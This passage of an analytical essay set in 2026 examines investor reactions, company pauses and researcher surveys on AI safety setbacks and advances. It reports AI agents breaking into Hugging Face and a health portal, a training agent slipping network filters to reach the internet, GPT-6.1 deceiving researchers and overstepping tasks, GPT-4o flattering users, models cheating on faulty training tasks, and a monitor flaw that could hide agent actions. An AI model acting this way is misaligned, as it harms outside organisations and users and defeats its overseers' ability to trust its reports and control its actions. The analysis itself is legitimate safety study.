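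However, the same suppliers would suffer if borrowing became harder, and investors were already nervous about that. AI companies had taken on a lot of debt, some suppliers were financing their own customers, and bond yields were at their highest in years. This could explain why shares fell so far on Monday, but it can't by itself explain why they fell that day, because none of it was new. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, told Reuters that leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if demand grew more slowly.

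These fixed commitments make profit fall faster than revenue in percentage terms. For example, if a data centre company has revenue of $100 million and fixed costs of $70 million, it makes a profit of $30 million. If revenue falls by 10%, profit falls by a third, to $20 million.

The delay to OpenAI's listing is a more serious complication because it was new information to investors. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing that same weekend, which disappointed anyone hoping to sell a stake and may have raised doubts about how OpenAI would pay for its computing power. This could explain much of SoftBank's fall and some of Nvidia's. Altman gave safety concerns as a reason for waiting, so the delay was arguably part of the same turn towards caution, and no calculation can separate their effects on share prices.

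Along with the proposal in his essay, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Investors who sold on Monday may have feared the agents themselves or the regulation that might follow. The investor Michael Burry suspected that the warnings were cover for slowing growth.

Even the size of the reaction is uncertain once the market's fall is taken out. When Nvidia was down 3.5% in early trading, the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.7%. Ignoring α, the abnormal return is:

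−3.5% − 1.5 × (−1.7%) = −0.95% if β is 1.5

−3.5% − 2 × (−1.7%) = −0.1% if β is 2

Nvidia therefore either lost about 1% or performed almost exactly as one would expect on a bad day for technology shares. Comparing Nvidia with the index is a problem because Nvidia is a large part of it, and the essay was probably one reason the market fell. The figures for the four companies also provide much less evidence than four independent results would, since all four were responding to the same weekend's news.

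Taken at face value, the falls imply only a modest slowdown. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all of a company's profits by one year lowers its value by 9%. Nvidia's 3% fall would then correspond to a one-in-three chance of a year's delay. Intel's 6% fall would correspond to a two-in-three chance, even though the chance of an industry-wide delay is the same for both companies. Investors must also have been reacting to something else, or have thought that a delay would hurt Intel more.

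Several analysts doubted that a slowdown would happen. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies slowing down while their rivals pushed ahead. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that developers could keep selling their current models during a pause, so growth would suffer little. If most investors agreed that a slowdown was unlikely, prices might fall only slightly even if investors greatly feared one.

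### Buying shares in a company that wants to slow down

Nine weeks after the sell-off, investors rushed to buy shares in Anthropic, whose chief executive had set it off. Bankers had expected to sell the shares for between $70 and $78 but sold them at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports.

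Investors clearly didn't see the summer's incidents as a reason to avoid AI developers, even though Anthropic had disclosed some of its own. But the incidents may still have lowered Anthropic's valuation. If they lowered it by 10%, the company would otherwise have sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.67 trillion, and nobody can observe that $170 billion difference. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and such rapid growth would easily have hidden the loss.

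The price was set on 18 November, the day OpenAI disclosed its agent's unused scripts for copying emails. A rival's failure can hurt a developer by bringing regulation on the whole industry, or help it by sending it worried customers if it has the better reputation for safety. This failure was small and the sale was almost complete, so the high price is not evidence of either effect.

Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic also seems to conflict with the fear of a slowdown. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure Anthropic's systems are safe. Dina reports that the founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they can keep that promise even if other shareholders object.

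Investors may have admired the promise, or thought that safer models would win more business customers. They may instead have expected that the promise wouldn't cost much. Anthropic seems unwilling to slow down alone, and it has strong financial reasons to keep growing. Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic told investors that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

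The 17% rise on the first day is weak evidence about any of this. Banks often price new shares low enough to sell easily, so first-day rises are common. Researchers also can't calculate a proper abnormal return for that day, because a newly listed share has no past returns from which to estimate α and β. Gong estimated them from 100 trading days of data, which researchers will have for Anthropic in about April 2027. They can then measure how investors react when a frontier developer whose business is almost entirely AI discloses a failure or releases a new model.

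## What developers did after setbacks and after advances

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 and later resumed most of it. They paused after advances as well as setbacks, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. A developer loses time and computing power when it stops a training run, so stopping one is better evidence of its priorities than a promise.

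### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Staff monitored reactions for two days, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

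OpenAI withdrew the new version quickly, but its decision to launch is more revealing. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small group of users given the new version with that of other users. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

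The users' approval was weak evidence, because people like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Testing for approval therefore favored the same flaw that the training had probably produced. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, so only its testers could have warned of the problem, and they had no score to weigh against the A/B results.

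OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model and the evidence against it was only qualitative.

### Stopping work after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before restarting it. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. If that hold began on 20 July, when staff connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, it lasted 39 days.

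OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products during the pause, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). *Pacing our model development*, the newsletter in which OpenAI told readers about the pause, also announced that the company was joining an AI infrastructure project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. A data centre can serve customers as well as train models, but a company that expected a long slowdown would have less reason to build one.

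OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and gives one figure. Its monitoring, which checks what models are doing and thinking, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a company with a fixed supply of computing power monitored everything, the share left for the models' own work would be:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.20) = 83%

Losing the other 17% for a year is equivalent to stopping for 61 days. Permanent monitoring could therefore cost more than the two-week pause that attracted the headlines. (OpenAI doesn't monitor everything, so its actual loss is smaller.)

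On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had also withdrawn a model trained for very long tasks from the employees who had been given access, because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company used the failures to build new tests.

### Advances that made companies more careful

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By the next day, it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was responding to what Astra could do. The model had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack or caused any other harm.

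OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The company also voluntarily told the White House that the release would be late (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April. It judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its own use of AI agents was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Public pressure doesn't explain the decision, since no outsider had been hurt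 and no journalist was asking questions.

In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to the practice tasks it uses to train its models. It was producing these tasks faster than it could check them, and models were learning to cheat on the faulty ones. During the freeze, which lasted roughly a month, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only after they were fixed. But reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in use.

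Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, to see what the checks might have prevented. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while publicly released versions of Claude behaved much better. This supports the company's claim that the freeze was worthwhile, although training only on faulty tasks exaggerates the effect of leaving a few in the mix.

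### Anthropic's turn to stop

These precautions did not prevent Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic reported three on 30 July, which Nolan's report counts as one, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth on 4 August. In all four, Claude models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged in its later assessment that its checks before release had not shown that its models would misbehave so badly.

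Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also halted training on its riskier tasks for several weeks. By 31 August, the external and internal evaluations had restarted and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending a manual check or better monitoring.

In mid-August Anthropic had sounded more confident, arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and citing its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI announced its pause a few days later, and commentators described OpenAI as the more cautious of the two companies. Anthropic may already have halted its riskier training by then, but it gives no exact dates, so outsiders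 can't tell which company stopped first.

### A second escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training reached the live internet again. It was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). In its *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the run was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

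The new monitoring did catch this attempt, about 15 minutes after the agent got out, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. The delay came from how OpenAI interpreted the danger. Under its August rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, but only for alerts of the highest priority. OpenAI found that its system had rated some similar escapes as less serious. Some reviews had also treated an escape as a failed attempt because the agent didn't find the information it was looking for.

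OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI develops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company calls this an 11-day pause, but that counts from the escape. The wider pause became public on 25 September and lasted six days if it began that day. In the meantime, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used.

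The public learned only on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in a separate review, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

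### The cancelled release

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI cancelled the release it had planned for October, as its promise after the GPT-4o episode required.

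Cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed the successor to GPT-6 Astra by 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before the cancellation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, since businesses don't want to pay for an agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work.

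OpenAI said GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg. Its replacement, GPT-6.2, more often failed to mention obstacles than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI may have judged this failing less serious than GPT-6.1's, but it did not wait for a model that was better in every respect.

### Comparing the decisions

The table uses the same questions for each case. The day counts run from the event to the first stop, so they include any time the company took to notice the event. For Astra, the event is OpenAI's conclusion on 6 August.

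| Trigger | Type | Days until first stop | What stopped | For how long | What went on | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users, April 2025 | Setback | 2 | The update | Permanently | ChatGPT, with the earlier version | None given |
| Anthropic's Mythos outgrows its defences, April 2026 | Advance | Not given | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams | Model development | About 150 engineers' time |
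| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Setback | About 9 | Risky research runs, some training, the largest run | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, products | "Great cost and delays", monitoring at about 20% |
| Claude models act on the live internet, reported from 30 July | Setback | Not given | Cyber evaluations, riskier training | Up to several weeks, longer for some tasks | Other training | None given |
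| Astra may be Critical, August | Advance | 1 | Astra work without stricter controls | Partly beyond 18 August | Astra work that met the controls | A later release |
| OpenAI agent reaches a chatbot, 20 September | Setback | Under 1 for the run, about 5 for the rest | Work with the most capable models | About 6 days | Security tests, released products | The affected model, which OpenAI will not train further |
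| GPT-6.1 fails internal tests, September | Setback | Not given | Its October release | Permanently | Other GPT-6 models | None given |

OpenAI acted within a day of its conclusion about Astra, but about nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Both responses were fast when measured from the day staff understood what had happened. The difference doesn't mean OpenAI took the advance more seriously, because it was already testing Astra for such abilities and knew when the results arrived, whereas the attack was unexpected.

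By December, the companies had restarted nearly everything of commercial value. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI says these rules slow its releases. The rules are probably a more important response than any of the pauses, because they still apply after the pauses have ended.

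The cases can't show whether developers react more strongly to setbacks than to advances. They include no similar companies that suffered the same failures and carried on, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how late its models would have been anyway. Developers usually respond to an advance by releasing it and starting on the next one, which no company announces as a decision, so the table includes only the unusual advances that made a company stop.

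Nearly all the details come from the companies themselves, which had reasons both to disclose problems and to keep quiet about them. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. On 11 August, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal 54 days earlier. It told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax. OpenAI published a long post about its safeguards on 18 August that did not mention the case. The company may still have been checking the facts, but readers would have thought the record more complete than it was.

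### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI had to weigh a setback against an advance in deciding what to do with GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level and began releasing it two days later. The company had been strengthening its safeguards since at least 7 August, so the decision was less hasty than it appears from those two dates.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also repeated the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol took these opportunities in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers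 and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also ran monitors that could stop the model mid-task.

Withholding Astra would also have hurt defenders, as well as customers who wanted it for work unrelated to hacking. The safeguards already interfere with some of that work, since OpenAI warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate tasks.

The refusal rate is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of:

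1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

Attempts aren't really independent, and OpenAI has other filters that may catch what the model doesn't refuse. But restricting features to approved testers protects the public only if no one else gets around the restriction.

The weight of Astra's perfect record in the tempting tests also depends on the number of tests. If there were 1,000, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean three or four misbehaving agents among 1,200, the number involved in July. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next. Weeks after OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", GPT-6.1 failed to stay within its authority, something Astra had done well.

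OpenAI judged its own evidence, and accounts differ on whether the team responsible for such judgements still exists. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says it has not, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The restrictions and the four weeks of extra work were real concessions to safety. But the published evidence shows only that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests, not that it was safe enough to release.

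### Rules made in advance

A safety framework is meant to commit a company to caution before it knows how much a delay will hurt it. OpenAI's rule about Critical models dates from December 2023, when no model was near that level. In August 2026 it required the company to slow down, even though a rival was competing for the same customers.

Such rules bind a company only until it changes them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still halted some training that summer, but continuing would no longer have broken that promise, and customers and regulators can't rely on a voluntary pause in advance.

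In 2025, OpenAI changed its framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause has a reasonable purpose, since withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people if it is already available elsewhere. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could weaken everyone's rules. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained Astra's release. It now plans to revise the framework again to cover training as well as release. That would close a gap exposed by the July attack, which did not involve a customer.

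### Whether one company should stop alone

The argument against one company pausing alone is that its rivals will carry on. They may take its customers and staff and build the same technology with less care, so the world is no safer and the careful company has lost its influence. In the race model described earlier, a company also cuts more corners when its lead shrinks, so the paused company might be less careful when it resumes.

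This argument depends on how much the rival responds. Suppose a careful company's work carries a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries 4%, or about 6% together. If the careful company stops and the rival doesn't change, the total falls to 4%. The pause is useless only if the rival's risk rises to about 6%, and harmful if it rises further. A rival can hardly respond that strongly to a pause of a week or two, but it might if the careful company stopped for a year.

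A pause also helps if the main danger comes from the company's own accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers, and stopping those runs kept the agents from doing more damage, whatever Anthropic or Google did.

The pauses of 2026 weaken the claim that stopping alone would ruin a developer. Bloomberg reported that after two pauses and a cancelled release, OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and claimed that its new model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work. But the pauses were short and partial, and Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer, which reduced OpenAI's disadvantage. No leading developer has stopped for long enough to fall behind, so the effect of doing so is untested.

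Anthropic distinguishes decisions a company can make by itself from limits on the pace of the whole industry. It wants industry-wide limits to be lawful and verifiable, with government involved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable rules instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, which it could do because evaluators don't have to slow a company down. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators.

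Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example contradicts the argument against pausing alone, since Meta waited without an agreement, but it doesn't show that a company would wait if the delay threatened its survival. In 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's warnings, saying that the safe way to develop AI was in the open. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales, but openness would let outsiders find faults that a company had missed or hidden.

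Developers need a government that is willing to enforce coordination, or at least permit it. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times. State law may offer another route. In its newsletter on the pause, OpenAI called for California to require companies to monitor their most advanced models during training and evaluation. Such a law would require OpenAI's rivals to do monitoring that OpenAI already does.

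### Incidents that get no response

Most organisations involved in AI incidents don't publish a detailed account, or any at all. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged a formal response in 48 of the incidents, or 5%. The figure is low partly because tagging began in 2023, but since then only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response.

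To count as having responded, an organisation only has to acknowledge the incident publicly. It doesn't have to explain the cause, compensate anyone or change anything. The true rate could still be higher than 5.8%, because the database relies mainly on media reports and its editors may miss a statement that no journalist covered. Many of the incidents are also scams or deepfakes whose makers are unknown and unlikely to respond.

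However, Richards and colleagues found that organisations were no more accountable when outsiders could identify them. When a large technology company had both built and used the system, many incidents drew few or no formal responses. Deepfakes with no known maker led to the strongest demands for new laws, perhaps because the victims could turn only to lawmakers.

Developers' responses also seem to depend on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users might get a blog post. OpenAI's behaviour fits this only partly. Hugging Face got a technical report and an outside review, but for ChatGPT's users OpenAI published a blog post and withdrew the flattering update within days. OpenAI could reverse that harm by restoring an old version, whereas harm from a break-in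 can seldom be reversed.

The sample is not representative, and it ends in March 2025, before any of the decisions in the table. It still helps correct the picture the table gives, because the cases with detailed accounts come from two companies under unusual scrutiny. Even those companies learn about some incidents late. The victims learn later still, and they can't ask for an explanation until they know an agent has been in their systems. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

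## How AI researchers and laboratory staff weigh the two

Staff at AI companies often learn of a failure before the people it harms do, and many own shares that gain value with each advance. In surveys, AI researchers say they want more safety work but disagree about whether to slow AI development. Many company staff have signed letters when doing so required little sacrifice, but far fewer have made larger sacrifices, such as resigning.

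### More safety research, but not slower progress

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked 1,329 of them how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which it defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Of this group, 70% wanted such research to have more priority than it had.

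Participants also chose the pace of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. If the people who answered this question and the one about safety research were alike, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress.

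These answers are compatible because the safety question involves no trade-off, so a researcher can hope that new money will pay for safety work while capability research continues as before. Participants were also less supportive of safety work when they had to compare it with other work. In the same survey, 54% called the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people actually want) very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

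In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 475 respondents had to choose between two priorities. Designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" was the choice of 77%, while 23% chose directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 76% of the respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who don't expect a project to succeed give up little by ranking it second, so the 77% may partly reflect doubts about AGI rather than caution.

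After the summer's incidents, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, apparently from the same poll. With only 103 people, chance alone could put the true share who want to slow down anywhere from 30% to 49%. That range includes the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, and the questions differed, so the poll is no evidence that the incidents changed researchers' minds.

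### A median that doubled

AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, long before any attacks by OpenAI's agents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 people. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

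The change is smaller than it looks, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. When the survey team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. If slightly more than 1% of respondents had instead answered below 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

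Wording affected the median as much as the passing year did. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and another about the same outcomes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, and the mean was also higher for the second. Yet loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

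Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames its question about extinction. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. The critics have a point about the exact numbers, since Grace and colleagues themselves treat such wording effects as a sign that the forecasts are unreliable. But under every wording, at least a sizeable minority of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

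O'Donovan and colleagues used an open question instead, asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. They present this as a correction to the attention that extinction receives, but someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about fake news, which is already here. People answering an open question name what comes to mind first, so they may leave out a risk they would concede if asked about it directly, as in the AI Impacts question.

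Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered it, compared with 10% for the latest round and about 8% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. If only half of those who didn't answer the 2023 survey wanted more priority for safety research, the share among everyone invited would be 53%, rather than the 70% found among respondents (0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 50%).

### Researchers hope for more than the public does

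O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024. They took some of their questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, so the researchers' answers to those questions can be compared directly with the public's. They found that researchers working in Britain did not differ much from those elsewhere.

According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Among the public, 28% thought the risks were greater. Yet the two groups chose the same three main harms from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more over the benefits, as 36% of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

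Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a sample of the public. They used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The table shows the groups as O'Donovan and colleagues report them.

| View of AI's risks and benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
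| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists is ambivalent. These scientists might react strongly to a breach and just as strongly to a launch. Averaging their overall attitudes would hide both reactions, because the result would match the average for people who care about neither.

Support for fast AI development can also go together with fear of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about half of the researchers they surveyed thought AGI was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5% against 1%).

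### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found that the least worried experts knew least about the theory of AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew at least fairly well what *instrumental convergence* is, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

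Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about the danger. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship programme.

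The survey also included a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then answered the same questions again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions hardly changed. This result does not support the idea that explaining the arguments is enough to make experts worry, though a five-minute passage is a poor substitute for years of study.

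The engineers and researchers from industry, fewer than 20 people, agreed more than academics or safety researchers that catastrophic risks are overstated. Surprisingly, they also disagreed most that safety work wastes time. They may value such work because it makes products more reliable, which has little to do with catastrophe.

### What laboratory staff say

None of these surveys has a representative sample of staff at frontier developers, and none asks people to rate setbacks and gains on the same scale. More than three-quarters of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked at universities or research organisations. The AI Impacts team thinks its latest survey probably under-represents frontier developers, because they now publish less at the conferences it recruits from.

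Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may therefore see more danger in a given advance because they expect it to have greater consequences.

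In autumn 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented.

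Nanda's estimate would not be unusual in the AI Impacts survey, where half of the researchers gave at least 10%, although their question also covered a permanent loss of human power. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* collects several higher estimates, including 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People choose whether to publish their estimates, and a colleague who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to do so.

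### What staff did, and what it could cost them

The number of staff who have acted on their views varies widely from case to case. The table compares four cases by how many people took part and what they stood to lose.

| Case | Who took part | Out of how many | What they risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to OpenAI's board, November 2023 | More than 700 | About 770 employees | Their shares, if the company collapsed, though Microsoft had offered them jobs |
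| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13, five of them still employed | More than 1,000 at OpenAI alone | Careers and, for some, shares |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,200 | No agreed total | Little, since senior executives signed too |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | 1 | Anthropic's whole staff | His job and unvested shares |

"Right to Warn" was an open letter from 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks without retaliation. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who had left OpenAI, had refused to sign an exit agreement barring him from criticising the company. He expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth, but OpenAI gave up its claim to them after journalists reported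 on the agreements.

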